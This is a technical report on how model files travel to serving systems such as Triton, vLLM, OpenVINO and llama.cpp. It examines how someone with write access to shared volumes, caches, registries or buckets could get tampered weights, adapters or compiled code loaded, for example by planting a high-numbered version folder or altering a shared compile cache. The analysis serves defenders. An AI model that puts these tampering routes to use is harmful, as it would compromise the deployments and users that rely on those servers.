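# Tampered model files in shared and copied container volumes

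## How does a model reach the server that runs it?

A machine-learning model is a set of files. To use one, a company copies the files from where the developer published them to a place where a serving system can load them. The serving system, or server, is the program that uses the model to answer requests. Common ones are Triton, TensorFlow Serving, vLLM and llama.cpp. On the way, the files usually pass through several kinds of storage, such as a public hub like Hugging Face, the company's own registry or storage bucket, and a disk shared by many machines. Anyone who can change a file in one of these places can change what the server runs, often without access to the server itself.

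OpenVINO Model Server, Intel's serving system, loads each model from a directory that keeps every version in its own numbered subfolder. According to OpenVINO's *Model Version Policy*, the server by default checks for new subfolders once a second, serves any it finds and makes the highest number the default version. The current documentation, OpenVINO's *Online Configuration Updates*, still describes automatic updates at a set interval. If several servers share one directory and somebody copies in a subfolder named 3 beside the existing 2, every server answers with the new model by default once the files have loaded. This happens without anyone approving the change, whether a colleague or an intruder uploaded the files.

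Sharing a folder in this way is ordinary practice. In NetApp's guide to deploying Triton, NVIDIA's serving system, four copies of the server use the same storage as their model directory. Triton picks up changed files automatically in only one of its three modes, and NVIDIA's *Model Management* advises against using that mode in production. In the mode called NONE, Triton ignores changes while it runs but still tries to load everything in the directory the next time it starts.

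### The files and where they live

A model artifact is any file a server needs to run a model. The weights, the numbers learned in training, make up nearly all of the bytes. The other files include a configuration file that describes the model's structure, a tokenizer that cuts text into the units the model reads, and often a chat template, a small script that turns a conversation into text for the model. Some models come with adapters, small sets of extra weights (usually LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation) that change a base model's behaviour, or with custom Python code for designs the server does not support by itself. A file's size is a poor guide to its importance. *Cloud-Native AI Model Management and Distribution for Inference Workloads* (Qi, Zhang and Zhou, 2026) includes a sample packing list in which two weight files take up 9.3 GB and the code file 394 bytes.

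Model weights come in several formats. Safetensors holds only numbers and a description of their layout. GGUF, which llama.cpp and Ollama use, puts weights, settings and a chat template into a single file. Pickle, Python's built-in storage format, can call functions when a program loads the file. Google Cloud recommends keeping .safetensors, .gguf and .pkl files in one central store.

Another kind of file, the compile cache, holds code that a serving system generated for a particular model during an earlier run and reuses at the next start. vLLM keeps this cache on local disk. *Fast Serverless LLM Cold Starts by Sharing and Prewarming Startup Work* (2026) attributes only 5–11% of a cold start (a start from nothing) to loading the weights, so operators have a strong reason to keep the cache.

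Most large deployments run their servers in containers. Each container starts from an image, which is a packaged, read-only file system. A registry is a service that stores and distributes images. A deployment can request an image by tag, a readable name such as "latest" that somebody can later move to different contents, or by digest, a cryptographic hash that identifies the exact contents. A container can write files while it runs, but Kubernetes' *Volumes* explains that those files are lost when the container crashes and restarts. Files that must outlast the container, or that several containers need, go into a volume, which is storage separate from the image. Mounting a volume makes it appear as a folder inside a container.

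Kubernetes, the most widely used system for running containers across many machines, calls each machine a node and starts containers in small groups called pods. A helper called an init container can run to completion before a pod's main container starts. Some volumes disappear with their pod, among them the type called emptyDir, which begins empty. Persistent volumes stay. A pod gets one through a persistent volume claim, a request for storage of a certain size and access mode, and Kubernetes' *Persistent Volumes* defines four such modes:

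- ReadWriteOnce: one node can mount the volume for reading and writing, and several pods on that node may use it.
- ReadOnlyMany: many nodes can mount it for reading.
- ReadWriteMany: many nodes can mount it for reading and writing.
- ReadWriteOncePod: a single pod can mount it.

Kubernetes uses access modes such as ReadOnlyMany mainly to match claims with suitable volumes. According to its documentation, these modes "do not enforce write protection" after mounting, so ReadOnlyMany alone does not prevent writes to the volume.

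### The delivery routes

Most of the routes that vendors document fall into seven types. They differ in who can write the model files and in what, if anything, still identifies the files' contents when the server loads them.

| Route | Who writes | Who reads | What identifies the contents at load time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Weights built into the image | Whoever builds and pushes the image | Every container started from it | The image digest, if the deployment names it |
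| Init container and temporary volume | The init container, at every pod start | One pod | The download address, with a revision only if someone added one |
| Shared volume filled once | A download job, and any pod with a writable mount | Every pod that mounts it | A folder name or cache label |
| Per-node cache | A download job on each node, and accounts with the right user number there | Pods on that node | The download address |
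| Streaming from object storage | Anyone with write access to the bucket | Each server, directly | The path, and a version if the bucket keeps versions |
| Image volume | Whoever pushes to the registry | Pods that refer to it | The digest, if the deployment names it |
| Copying from another server's GPU | The server that loaded first | Every later server | A label computed from the model and its settings |

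Building the weights into the image is the easiest arrangement to reason about. The model and server travel together, and a deployment that specifies the image's digest either gets exactly those bytes or fails. However, the digest doesn't reveal which revision on the hub the builder started from. The main drawback is size. According to Qi and colleagues, a single model checkpoint can be anywhere from tens of gigabytes to several terabytes, which makes the images very slow to transfer.

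An init container avoids that by fetching the model just before the server starts. KServe, an open-source system for serving models on Kubernetes, includes one called the storage initializer. It downloads the model into a local folder from Amazon, Google or Azure storage, a web address, a Git repository or Hugging Face. Each new pod repeats the download, so two copies of the same server that start a day apart can end up with different files if the address does not pin a revision. A temporary volume is deleted with its pod, which removes any tampered files but also the evidence of tampering.

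Repeating the download also uses a lot of bandwidth. NVIDIA's *ModelExpress* gives the example of ten servers that each fetch the 806 GiB DeepSeek-V4 Pro, about 8 TiB of identical data in total. To avoid this, one job can download the model to a shared volume that all the servers read. Sharing a model this way is not new. NVIDIA's example for Triton version 20.12 had three copies of the server read one model from a network file share.

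KServe can also keep a cache on each node's disk. An administrator names a model and a group of nodes, KServe starts a download job on every node in the group, and an agent on each node tracks which models have arrived. A server gets the cached copy if its model address matches the cache's address. In KServe's example, that address is the model's name on Hugging Face without a revision, and KServe's guide doesn't describe any comparison of file contents. Two nodes filled in different weeks could therefore hold different files and both report the model as downloaded. The cache folder must belong to user ID 1000, which many Linux systems also assign to the first ordinary login account.

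A server can also stream a model's weights without writing them to disk. SGLang, another serving system, accepts a bucket path in place of a folder but supports only safetensors on this route. ModelExpress has a similar option that passes the weights through a small buffer in main memory to the GPU. Streaming leaves no local file to hash, so the operator depends on whatever records the bucket keeps, and Qi and colleagues list weak version management as a drawback of object storage.

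The image volume, the newest registry-based route, was declared stable in Kubernetes version 1.36. It mounts the contents of an image or artifact from a registry as a folder, so the model has its own digest without being packaged in the server's image. Qi and colleagues' format also lists a separate digest for each weight, configuration and code file. (They maintain the tools they recommend, and they give no figures for how often companies use the ad hoc scripts and manual copying they criticise.) But their deployment example refers to the model by the tag "v1", and Kubernetes' *Use an Image Volume With a Pod* also uses a tag. Both examples set the node to download only if it has no copy. If someone moves the tag, nodes with the old contents keep them, while nodes without a copy download the new ones.

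### Copying weights from a running server

A new server can load a model fastest by copying it from the GPU memory of a server that already has it loaded. The copy uses remote direct memory access (RDMA), which lets one machine read another's memory over the network without involving the other machine's processor. *Let Tensors Fly* (LMSYS, 2025) describes how SGLang does this. The new server sends a web request to a running server, receives the keys to the memory regions that hold the weights, and reads the weights. This cuts loading time for DeepSeek-R1 from minutes to seconds. A planner pairs servers that run the same model and split it across GPUs in the same way. LMSYS does not describe a checksum.

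ModelExpress is a distribution service in which the first server loads a model from storage, and every compatible server after it copies the model from a peer and then becomes a source itself. To find peers, ModelExpress computes an identifier from the model and the runtime settings that determine how its weights are laid out in memory. As NVIDIA describes it, this checks whether two servers are compatible, and a tampered model would pass because it has the same shape as a clean one. Cleaning up the storage may therefore not be enough. If the first server loaded an altered file, later servers can keep copying it from one another for as long as one of them is running.

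Servers split model weights across GPUs, convert them to lower precision and rearrange them. These legitimate changes alter the bytes, so the published digest can't be used to verify the result. *FlashBoot* (2026), a research system, makes the changes once in advance and then treats the result as an "opaque byte range".

*60x Faster Cold Starts* (Farias and Sammons, 2026) describes the most careful checks on this route, those of the video-generation company Runway. Two servers count as a match only if they agree on a hash of the model's configuration, which includes a checksum of the weight file. After the copy, the receiver takes 100 values from each block of weights, hashes them and compares the result with hashes that the first server stored when it loaded from disk. If a fraction *f* of a block has changed, a sample of 100 random values misses the change with probability (1 − *f*)^100.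 That is 37% when 1% of the block has changed and 90% when 0.1% has. The check will almost certainly catch random damage spread over hundreds of blocks, but it will often miss a small change confined to one block. It also can't detect a change made before the first load, because the stored hashes then come from the altered file. These limits aren't failings, since Farias and Sammons built the system to catch silent corruption, not tampering by an adversary. As an example of such corruption, they report a bug that filled part of a video model with meaningless numbers, while the server kept running and produced gray frames.

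ModelExpress also copies compile caches between servers. Copying both weights and caches cut the start-up time for DeepSeek-V4 Pro from 8 minutes to 1 minute 44 seconds. The receiving server verifies the caches before installing them, but NVIDIA does not specify what it checks them against. Because these caches contain compiled code, the server receives program code from its peer as well as weights.

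An operator may not know how a given server got its model. ModelExpress tries a peer first, then streaming, then direct reads from local storage, then ordinary file loading. NVIDIA's *Model Caching* says that if a server cannot reach the folder where ModelExpress has cached the model, it silently downloads the model from Hugging Face instead. The operator then believes the files came from the internal cache when they came from the public hub.

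### NVIDIA Dynamo's shared claim

In the same guide, NVIDIA recommends a simpler method for smaller clusters running Dynamo, its software for running language models across many GPUs. NVIDIA says all current Dynamo recipes follow this method, which has three steps.

1. The operator creates a claim named "model-cache" with 100 GiB and the mode ReadWriteMany, so that several pods can mount it at once.
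2. A one-time job mounts the claim and downloads the model into it. The example fetches Qwen3-0.6B at revision "main".
3. The worker pods, which run vLLM, mount the claim at the path where Hugging Face's software expects its cache.

The weak point in the second step is that it downloads from the branch "main". The branch's contents change whenever the model's owner commits to it, so the same job can fetch different files next month. The setting also accepts a commit hash, which would keep the files the same. The job also installs its download tools from the public Python package index without fixing their versions, so one more party could influence the files written to the volume.

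The example sets no read-only flag in the third step, so each worker can write to the files that all the others load, as far as file permissions allow. By contrast, NVIDIA's *Helm Model Caching* describes how the company's own agent for its Cloud Functions service lets one job write to the cache, then gives every workload read-only access. Even there, the agent marks a cache as filled and relies on that mark when reusing it, so it would not check whether a file had changed since.

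Dynamo's recipe preserves the model's revision in a folder name. Hugging Face's cache puts each download into a folder named after its commit hash, and NVIDIA tells operators to look up that folder because one kind of deployment file needs its path. The folder keeps that name even if someone changes a file inside it. Dynamo's source code contains a routine that compares a file on disk with a recorded hash, and the comments in Docs.rs' *dynamo-llm 1.2.1* give the tokenizer file as an example, but the recipe has no such check for the weights.

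To find the commit hash, NVIDIA's guide suggests starting a small general-purpose container that mounts the claim and lists its folders. The command is harmless, but it shows that a pod with no part in serving can mount the model store, again without a read-only flag, so such a pod could also write to it. The guide also offers a second claim for vLLM's compile cache. Workers generate this cache themselves, so at least one needs write access, and the others then reuse the code it writes.

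The manual's example works without pinning the commit or mounting the volume claim read-only, though a careful operator can do both in a few minutes. People start from examples like this one, but it doesn't show how common the setup is in real deployments.

### What copying a volume keeps and loses

Operators copy whole volumes to fill a second cluster, build a test environment or restore a backup. Kubernetes can create a new claim from a snapshot, which is the state of a volume at one moment, or clone an existing claim directly. Both methods reproduce the entire file system, including the current model, older versions, adapters from past experiments, compile caches, and the owner and permissions of every file. If everyone could write to a folder in the test cluster, everyone can still write to it when the volume is copied to production. Old data can also carry over without copying. Under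 the Retain policy, data stays on the storage after its claim is deleted, and an administrator who reuses that storage has to clean it by hand.

Tools that copy file by file behave less uniformly:

- An archive made with tar keeps links and permissions, and restores the original owners if the administrator account unpacks it.
- Docker's copy command, docker cp, assigns files that it copies into a container to the container's root user unless told to keep the owners.
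- The synchronisation tool rsync leaves files in the destination that no longer exist in the source, unless the operator asks it to delete them. It also skips any file whose size and modification time match, without comparing the contents, unless the operator asks for checksums. Synchronising again from a clean source is therefore not a reliable way to repair an altered copy.

In Hugging Face's cache, the folder named after the commit contains mostly symbolic links to files in a neighbouring folder, where they are stored under names derived from their hashes. A tool that copies the links as links has to copy both folders, while one that follows them writes ordinary files and loses the hash names. A link can also point outside the volume, to a path that leads somewhere else on the new machine.

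Copying a model leaves its bytes unchanged, so anyone can still compute a digest of the copy, but the value to compare it with is often lost. In a typical case from NVIDIA's *Model Caching with Fluid*, a job downloads a model by name and copies the folder to a bucket, under a path that consists only of the model's name. Recent versions of Hugging Face's download tool leave the commit hash in a text file in a hidden subfolder, and a recursive copy may include it, but anyone who can replace the weights in the bucket can also edit that file. A Kubernetes clone keeps slightly more, because the new volume claim records the claim or snapshot it came from. This traces the volume one step back but gives no information about individual files.

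### The attacker

For all of these routes, the relevant attacker can write to one point along the way but does not control the server. This could be someone with a stolen key to the storage bucket, push access to the registry, commit rights to the model's page on the hub, or a node login whose user ID matches that of the cache's owner. It could also be a compromised notebook that mounts the same volume claim as the servers. The attacker can add, replace or delete files at that point, perhaps only for a few minutes. They cannot change the server's image or start-up command, read its memory or act as the cluster's administrator.

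This report covers only attackers who don't already control the server. Someone who does can make it return any answer, whatever its files contain, so checking the files wouldn't help. The open question is whether an outsider can change a file to take control of the server, or to change the model's answers without controlling it.

If servers share a writable volume claim or a compile cache, or copy weights from GPU to GPU, an attacker who takes over one server can also tamper with what another loads.

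## When does a server load a new model file by itself?

An attacker who has changed a file in a model directory still needs a server to read it. Four kinds of event make a server read the file: the server starts, a timer fires, a user requests a model that isn't in memory, or an administrator sends a load command. Most serving systems respond to more than one of these events, and disabling one doesn't disable the others.

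| Serving system | At startup | On a timer | On a user's request | On a command |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Triton | Everything in the directory, or only listed models in explicit mode | In poll mode | No | In explicit mode |
| TensorFlow Serving | The highest version of each configured model | Yes | No | Yes, through a new configuration |
| OpenVINO Model Server | The highest version of each configured model | Yes, every second by default | Only to reload a model it unloaded while idle | Yes |
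| vLLM | The base model and any listed adapters | No | Adapters, if the operator enables this | Adapters, if the operator enables this |
| llama.cpp in router mode | Usually nothing, but it lists the available models | No | Yes, by default | Yes |

### Triton's three modes

In Triton's default mode, NONE, the server doesn't apply changes to the model directory until its next start, and load and unload commands return an error. Changes can still take effect later, because containers restart for ordinary reasons such as a crash or a node upgrade, and extra copies of the server may start when traffic is high. Each new process reads the whole directory, so it also loads a model folder that somebody added weeks earlier.

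An older edition of NVIDIA's Triton manual gives POLL as the default, so servers of that generation picked up changes unless the operator turned polling off. The default had changed to NONE by release 23.02, according to the built-in help text that the GitHub user enricorotundo (2023) copied into *Tritonserver tritonserver:23.02-py3 flags*. The correct advice about Triton's default behaviour therefore depends on the age of the server.

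In EXPLICIT mode, the operator lists the models to load at startup. An empty list loads none, and an asterisk loads all. Loading a model after startup requires a command. The list names models but not versions, so a restarted server still chooses among whatever version folders it finds for each model.

POLL mode checks the directory at an interval that the operator sets. NVIDIA lists the changes that Triton acts on in this mode:

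- a version folder that appears or disappears
- a whole model folder that appears or disappears
- a change to config.pbtxt, the file in a model's own folder that holds its settings
- a change to a label file, which gives names to a classifier's outputs

The list does not include overwritten weight files. A change to the settings usually makes Triton unload the model and load it again, and NVIDIA warns that even a stray file, such as the temporary file some text editors create, can cause a full reload. Either kind of reload could bring in weights that somebody had replaced earlier. NVIDIA also allows operators to change most of a model's files once it has fully loaded, so the files on disk and the model in memory can differ for a long time without anything being wrong.

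Triton can read several model directories at once. According to the help text that enricorotundo copied, a model becomes unavailable if its name appears in more than one of them. Someone who can write to the least important directory could therefore make a model in another directory unavailable by adding a folder with the same name.

### Numbered version folders

TensorFlow Serving uses numbered version folders in the same way as OpenVINO Model Server. A background thread checks the model's folder for changes at intervals. In TensorFlow's example, the folder contains "baz", "123" and "456". The thread ignores "baz" and selects 456, the largest number, as the only version to serve.

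The rule doesn't depend on when a folder arrived or who made it. If an intruder adds a folder named 999999, it outranks the current version and every later release until somebody notices the unusual number.

An operator can turn off OpenVINO's one-second checks by setting the interval to zero, according to OpenVINO's *Model Server Parameters*. TensorFlow's configuration guide names the equivalent flag but gives no default. In TensorFlow Serving, a zero interval instead makes the server poll exactly once, according to *Package tensorflow.serving*. That poll happens when the server starts, so a restart still picks up the highest-numbered version.

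Both systems can also watch their configuration file. TensorFlow Serving does so if the operator sets a separate polling interval, which is 60 seconds in TensorFlow's example. It then serves only the models listed in the new file, so if the old file listed model A and the new one lists only model B, the server loads B and unloads A. OpenVINO checks its configuration file on the same timer as the version folders.

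According to OpenVINO's documentation, the server doesn't detect edits to the files inside a version it has already deployed. It picks up the edited files the next time it loads that version, which can happen without a restart. OpenVINO reloads all versions of a model when that model's configuration changes, so a colleague who adjusts an unrelated setting can put the altered files into service.

OpenVINO Model Server can also download a model from Hugging Face before serving it. If the directory already contains files for that model, the server uses them unless the operator has told it to overwrite them, so restarting it without the overwrite setting does not repair an altered copy.

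### Loading on a user's request

vLLM can look for adapters while it runs. When a request names an adapter that vLLM hasn't loaded, a plugin called the filesystem resolver searches a directory for it. vLLM's *LoRA Resolver Plugins* uses a request for "my_sql_adapter" as its example:

1. The plugin looks for a folder called my_sql_adapter in the adapter directory.
2. If the folder exists, the plugin reads its configuration file and checks that the file is valid and matches the base model.
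3. vLLM loads the adapter and answers the request with it.
4. The adapter stays available for later requests.

A vLLM server loads a new adapter by itself only if the operator has enabled this. The server must start with LoRA support, VLLM_ALLOW_RUNTIME_LORA_UPDATING must be true, and VLLM_LORA_RESOLVER_CACHE_DIR must contain the path of the adapter directory. A third variable, VLLM_PLUGINS, lists the plugins to load. If it is unset, vLLM loads every available plugin, and only an empty value makes it load none. Since the filesystem resolver comes with vLLM, the first two variables may be enough to activate it.

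vLLM's *LoRA Adapters* describes a second built-in plugin, which downloads adapters from Hugging Face repositories that the operator has listed. If several plugins are active, vLLM tries them in order and uses the first adapter it finds. A planted folder in the local directory could therefore take the place of an adapter that the operator expected to come from a bucket. (The same variable that permits these plugins also opens a web endpoint for loading adapters, and vLLM advises against all of this in production outside an isolated, trusted environment.)

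llama.cpp's server gained a router mode in December 2025. An operator who starts the server without naming a model gets a router, a process that keeps a list of models, starts a separate process for each one that users ask for, and forwards their requests to it. According to Debian's *README.md* for llama.cpp, the models can come from the download cache, from a folder of GGUF files or from a file of saved settings called presets. By default, a request for a listed model loads it. The operator can switch automatic loading off for the whole server, but a request can also carry its own autoload setting.

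The router lists its models only at startup, at least in build 8611 of llama.cpp. There, *server-models.cpp* reads all three sources once, and a developer's comment marks refreshing the list of cached models as still to be done. The router can't load an unlisted model, so a new GGUF file has no effect until the router restarts. If a cached model and one in the folder share a name, the router uses the one in the folder, so a new file there can also displace a model the operator downloaded earlier.

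A server can load a changed file under an existing name without a restart. The router's list holds names and launch settings, and the process that serves a model opens the file each time it loads, which can happen many times a day. *New in llama.cpp* gives a default limit of four models in memory at once. When a user requests a fifth, the router unloads the least recently used one, and the server reads that model's file again at the next request for it. Someone who has replaced a file could therefore trigger the reload by requesting other models.

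llama.cpp also has an optional sleep setting, which unloads a model after a period without requests and reloads it when one arrives. OpenVINO has a similar option, off by default. An OpenVINO server continues to report the model as available while it is out of memory, so an ordinary status check wouldn't show that a reload had taken place. A separate metric, which drops from 1 to 0 during the unload, would.

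### Loading on an administrator's command

In practice, an administrator's command is a web request or similar network call. MLServer, a serving system from Seldon, loads every model in its directory at startup, then loads or unloads models on command through an interface based on Triton's. The example commands in Seldon's *Model Repository API* carry no password or key, although they go to a server on the operator's own machine. TensorFlow Serving accepts a whole new configuration by network call.

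A person decides when to load the model here, but MLServer's load command includes the model's name and nothing about its contents. An administrator who unloads a model to free memory and loads it again an hour later gets whatever is in the folder by then.

### Folder 8: a worked example

Suppose a shared volume holds a fraud-detection model in folders 1 to 7. Three replicas (identical copies of the server), A, B and C, mount the volume and serve version 7. At 10:00 somebody adds folder 8. At 14:00 replica B crashes and Kubernetes restarts it. The last column shows what happens if the operator has pinned version 7 (configured the servers to serve only that version).

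| Server | After 10:00 | After B restarts at 14:00 | With version 7 pinned |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TensorFlow Serving | A, B and C find folder 8 at their next poll and switch to it | B loads version 8 again | All stay on 7 |
| OpenVINO Model Server | A, B and C find folder 8 within about a second and switch once it has loaded | B loads version 8 again | All stay on 7 |
| Triton, POLL | A, B and C find folder 8 at their next poll, and the model's version policy decides whether it becomes the default | B follows the same policy | All stay on 7 |
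| Triton, NONE | All stay on 7 | B moves to 8 if the policy selects the newest version, while A and C stay on 7 | All stay on 7 |
| Triton, EXPLICIT | All stay on 7 until a load command arrives | B behaves as in NONE if its startup list includes the model, and otherwise has no model | All stay on 7 |

vLLM and llama.cpp have no version folders. The nearest equivalent for vLLM is a new adapter folder called fraud-v8. Each replica loads it when the first request for that name reaches that replica, so A might have it at 10:05 and C never. For llama.cpp the equivalent is a new file, fraud-v8.gguf. All three routers reject requests for it until 14:00, after which B accepts them and A and C still don't. In both systems, users who go on asking for fraud-v7 notice nothing.

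Triton's NONE mode gives the most confusing result. If a load balancer spreads requests evenly, a third of them go to version 8 from 14:00, so the same transaction can pass or fail depending on which replica handles it. An investigator who looks for a change at 14:00 will find only a crash, because the change happened four hours earlier.

A polling server can also return to an earlier model version. If the intruder deletes folder 8 at 11:00, 7 is again the highest number, and TensorFlow Serving goes back to it. The directory then looks as it did at 09:59, and the evidence of what happened in between is in the servers' logs, if the operator kept them.

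A 10 GB file takes 80 seconds to copy over a connection of one gigabit per second, so folder 8 wouldn't arrive all at once, as the table assumes. A server that polls every second checks the folder about 80 times before the copy is complete. NVIDIA objects to POLL mode in production because Triton doesn't coordinate its checks with whoever is writing the files, so it can act on a partial change. With TensorFlow Serving, an operator can avoid the problem by copying the files into a folder whose name isn't a number, which the server ignores, and renaming it to a number when the copy is complete. The rename is also a natural place for an approval step, though the server doesn't require one.

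A pin specifies only a folder's number, not its contents, so pinning is not a complete remedy even though it gives the same answer in every row of the table. If the intruder overwrites the files in folder 7 instead of adding folder 8, B loads the altered files at 14:00 despite the pin.

An intruder may also be able to change the version pin. In TensorFlow's Docker example, the configuration file is in the same mounted folder as the models, the mount isn't read-only, and the server rereads the file every 60 seconds. OpenVINO has a setting that puts the configuration file inside the model directory by default. Anyone who can add folder 8 to such a directory can probably also edit the line that pins version 7.

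### Why operators want this

Automatic loading lets an operator replace a model without interrupting the service. Triton loads a new version in the background while the old one keeps serving requests. If someone removes a version, requests in progress can still finish on it. If a reload fails, the old model stays in place. Without automatic loading, an operator would have to restart servers in turn and have enough spare machines to handle the traffic during the restarts.

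TensorFlow Serving also supports gradual releases. For example, the operator serves versions 42 and 43 together, labels them "stable" and "canary", and sends a small share of the traffic to the canary. If version 43 performs well, the operator moves the "stable" label to it, and client programs don't have to change. If it later performs badly, the operator moves the label back. This review is good at catching a model that has become worse at its job, but an intruder's model that behaves normally on ordinary traffic would pass it.

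Loading on request saves memory. A company may have dozens of models that each get a few requests an hour, and keeping all of them on GPUs would be wasteful. The saving is larger for adapters. An adapter of rank *r* for a *d* by *k* matrix needs *r*(*d* + *k*) numbers. The example configuration in vLLM's documentation has rank 16 and changes two weight matrices in each layer, with Llama-2-7B as the suggested base model. With *d* = *k* = 4,096, that is 131,072 numbers per matrix. The total over 32 layers is about 8.4 million, or 0.12% of the base model's 6.7 billion. One server can therefore hold one base model and many adapters, and listing each adapter in a start command would soon become impractical.

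In some settings, a person couldn't review each update. vLLM describes reinforcement learning systems in which a training program continuously produces new adapter weights and swaps them into a running server under the same name.

### What the servers check before loading

The documented checks mostly test whether a model will run. OpenVINO rejects a configuration file that doesn't fit the required structure and leaves the current models unchanged. If only one new model has invalid settings, such as a nonexistent path, OpenVINO skips that model and logs an error. Triton marks a model it can't load as unavailable, but it doesn't require a complete settings file. According to the 2023 help text, it fills in missing settings unless the operator disables this.

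vLLM checks that an adapter's rank is within the server's limit and that the adapter belongs to the base model. The second check sounds like a test of origin, but it relies on a line of text in the adapter's own configuration file. Whoever made the adapter also wrote that line.

Format checks have gaps too. vLLM has an option to serve adapters with two different internal layouts side by side. The operator declares each adapter's layout, and vLLM doesn't check the declaration against the file. If the declaration is wrong, the weights go in the wrong places and the model produces garbage, with no error at load time.

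None of these manuals describes a built-in check of who wrote a file, which revision it came from or whether anyone approved it. Triton accepts add-ons called repository agents, which can run an operator's own checks while a model loads, but the operator has to set them up. Without such checks, a model file only has to be in the right place for these servers to load it, so anyone who can write to the directory can release a model.

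## Who can change the files in a model directory?

Serving systems load whatever is in the model directory because their makers leave it to operators to control who can write there. NVIDIA's *Secure Deployment Considerations* for Triton says that allowing model updates while the server runs, through either polling or load commands, "can lead to arbitrary code execution", which means an attacker can run any program on the server. Some of Triton's backends (the components that execute models) run code from the model directory. Triton does not sandbox this code, so it can use the same files, credentials and network connections as the process that runs it. NVIDIA tells operators to restrict write access to the directory and makes the developer who deploys the system responsible for its security.

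This warning is about changes to a running server, but in the default mode, NONE, Triton loads a planted file the next time it restarts. NVIDIA gives a similar warning about three other folders, which hold the program libraries for Triton's backends, repository agents and caches. Protecting the model directory achieves little if one of these folders is on a volume that others can write to.

vLLM's developers make the same assumption about caches. According to vLLM's *Security*, the server treats its cache directories as private and trusted. It loads their contents without a cryptographic check, even when the file format can run code. The developers advise operators to treat the cache with the same care as the vLLM installation itself.

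### The shared compile cache

In NVIDIA's Dynamo guide, the worker pods mount the volume claim for vLLM's compile cache at /home/dynamo/.cache/vllm, without a read-only flag. vLLM keeps most of its caches there by default, so the volume also receives tokenizer files and other assets that vLLM downloads. vLLM's developers warn against sharing this folder with untrusted users or mounting it from untrusted storage.

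The two pieces of advice don't strictly contradict each other, because an operator may trust all of the workers. But an attack can make a trusted worker untrustworthy. Suppose eight workers share a compile cache and an attacker takes over one of them through a flaw in how it handles images. The attacker can alter the compiled code that the other seven load when they next start, and replacing the first worker doesn't undo the change. If each worker had a private cache, the attacker would still control only the first worker.

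File permissions don't help much here. vLLM's developers recommend letting only the owner of the server process read and write the cache. But workers started from the same image normally run under the same user ID, so the file system treats all eight workers as the same owner.

Sharing the cache is reasonably safe if every pod that can write to it runs the same image for the same team, with the same credentials and the same exposure to outside users. An attacker who takes over one worker then gains little that they couldn't get by attacking another directly, except a way to stay after a clean-up. Sharing is unsafe if one pod is much easier to attack than the others, such as an experimental worker that runs custom code from a public hub, or if the workers serve different customers. The same test applies to the claim that holds the model, although workers only need to read the weights.

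### How Kubernetes decides who can write

On Kubernetes, a process can change a file on a volume only if its pod can mount the volume, its container's mount is writable, and the file's permissions let the process's user or group write. Each of these settings is easy to mistake for full protection.

A pod mounts a volume by naming its claim. Each claim belongs to a namespace, a division of the cluster that often corresponds to a team or project, so anyone who may create pods in that namespace can normally mount its model claims. With ReadWriteMany, all of these pods can have write access at once. Even ReadWriteOnce allows access from several pods on the same node, unless their security labels differ, according to Red Hat's *Persistent volumes with RWO access mode permissions*. Only ReadWriteOncePod, which Kubernetes (2021) added in version 1.22, limits access to a single pod, so servers that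 share a model can't use it.

A volume's access mode doesn't prevent writes after the volume is mounted. Hogan (2020), in *Read-Only Persistent Volumes on vSAN File Services*, confirmed this on VMware's storage with two pods that used a ReadOnlyMany claim. Only one pod had a read-only flag in its own settings, and the other could still write to the volume.

The read-only flag applies only to one pod's use of the volume. Suppose servers A and B mount a claim read-only and training job C mounts it with write access. A can't change a file, but if C changes one, A and B read the new contents because all three use the same storage. A's read-only mount therefore stops an attacker who has taken over A from altering the volume, but it doesn't protect A from anyone else's changes.

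*Model Cache Proposal* (Dong, 2024), a design document for KServe, explains that the init container that downloads a model mounts a temporary volume with write access, and the server then mounts the same volume read-only.

A container that doesn't run as root, the administrator account, may be unable to use the files on a volume because of who owns them. The usual remedy is fsGroup, a pod setting that gives a group number. Each time a pod mounts the volume, Kubernetes changes the group and permissions of all the files and folders, with a few exceptions, so that the pod can read and write them (Kubernetes, 2020). The example in Kubernetes' *Configure a Security Context for a Pod or Container* runs processes as user 1000 with primary group 3000 and sets fsGroup to 2000.

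A pod's fsGroup setting can give it write access to a volume that it only needs to read. If an administrator has set permissions so that only the download job can write, a later pod with an fsGroup setting can undo this for the whole volume. Whether this happens depends on the storage driver, which can declare that it doesn't support these permission changes, according to Kubernetes' *CSI Driver fsGroup Support*.

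Operators who run containers without Kubernetes face the same problem. Intel's inference containers run as user 1001 and need to download a model into a folder on the host, the machine that runs the containers. Intel's *Model Caching* first suggests giving that folder the permission code 1777. The 777 lets every user on the machine write to the folder. The 1 sets the "sticky bit", which stops users from deleting each other's files but not from adding new ones.

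At startup, Intel's software checks the cache for a folder with the model's publisher and name. If the folder exists, the software uses it; otherwise, it downloads the model from Hugging Face. A local user who creates that folder before the first download could therefore supply the model. Intel also describes a narrower option that gives write access only to group 0, the root group, and its Kubernetes example sets fsGroup to 0. But processes in many container images belong to group 0 by default, so more processes may have write access than the operator expects.

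### The usual writers

The **download job** needs write access, so restricting the servers can't remove the risk of tampering. In NVIDIA's Dynamo example, the job mounts the whole claim, not just the folder for the model it fetches, so a job that downloads a small test model could alter a production model stored beside it. The job ends when the download finishes, but anyone allowed to create it can usually create another.

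**Other containers on the claim** often have write access because no one has set their mounts to read-only. In a guide to NVIDIA's NIM Operator, a tool for running NVIDIA's packaged models on Kubernetes, the read-only setting is "false" by default. (Mintlify, a documentation host, publishes the guide, which may not be NVIDIA's own.) In the guide's shared-cache example, two services mount the same claim with the setting changed to "true". Without that line, a service would have write access to the other's model.

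Listing the pods that mount a claim may not reveal everything that can change its files. In Dong's proposal, teams in different namespaces share a cached model through separate volumes and claims that point to the same folder on a node's disk. An administrator who checks one namespace would see only that namespace's claim. Authentication and authorisation for models are outside the proposal's goals. The proposal also treats the files at a given address as unchanging, so KServe wouldn't download them again.

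**Notebooks and training jobs** legitimately need write access when they save finished models to the volume that the servers read. They are hard to control because they are meant to run code that people write or install that day. If a data scientist installs a malicious package in a notebook with write access to the production volume, the package can replace a production model without attacking the server.

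**Node administrators** can change files on the node's disk directly, regardless of the claims' settings. A pod can get similar access through a hostPath mount, which makes a folder on the node available inside a container without a claim. Mintlify's guide recommends hostPath only for development and single-node clusters. NVIDIA's example command for starting Triton in Docker mounts a host folder without a read-only flag and runs the server as user 1000. If the host's first login account has that user ID and owns the folder, the server can write to its model directory, and so can anyone who uses the account.

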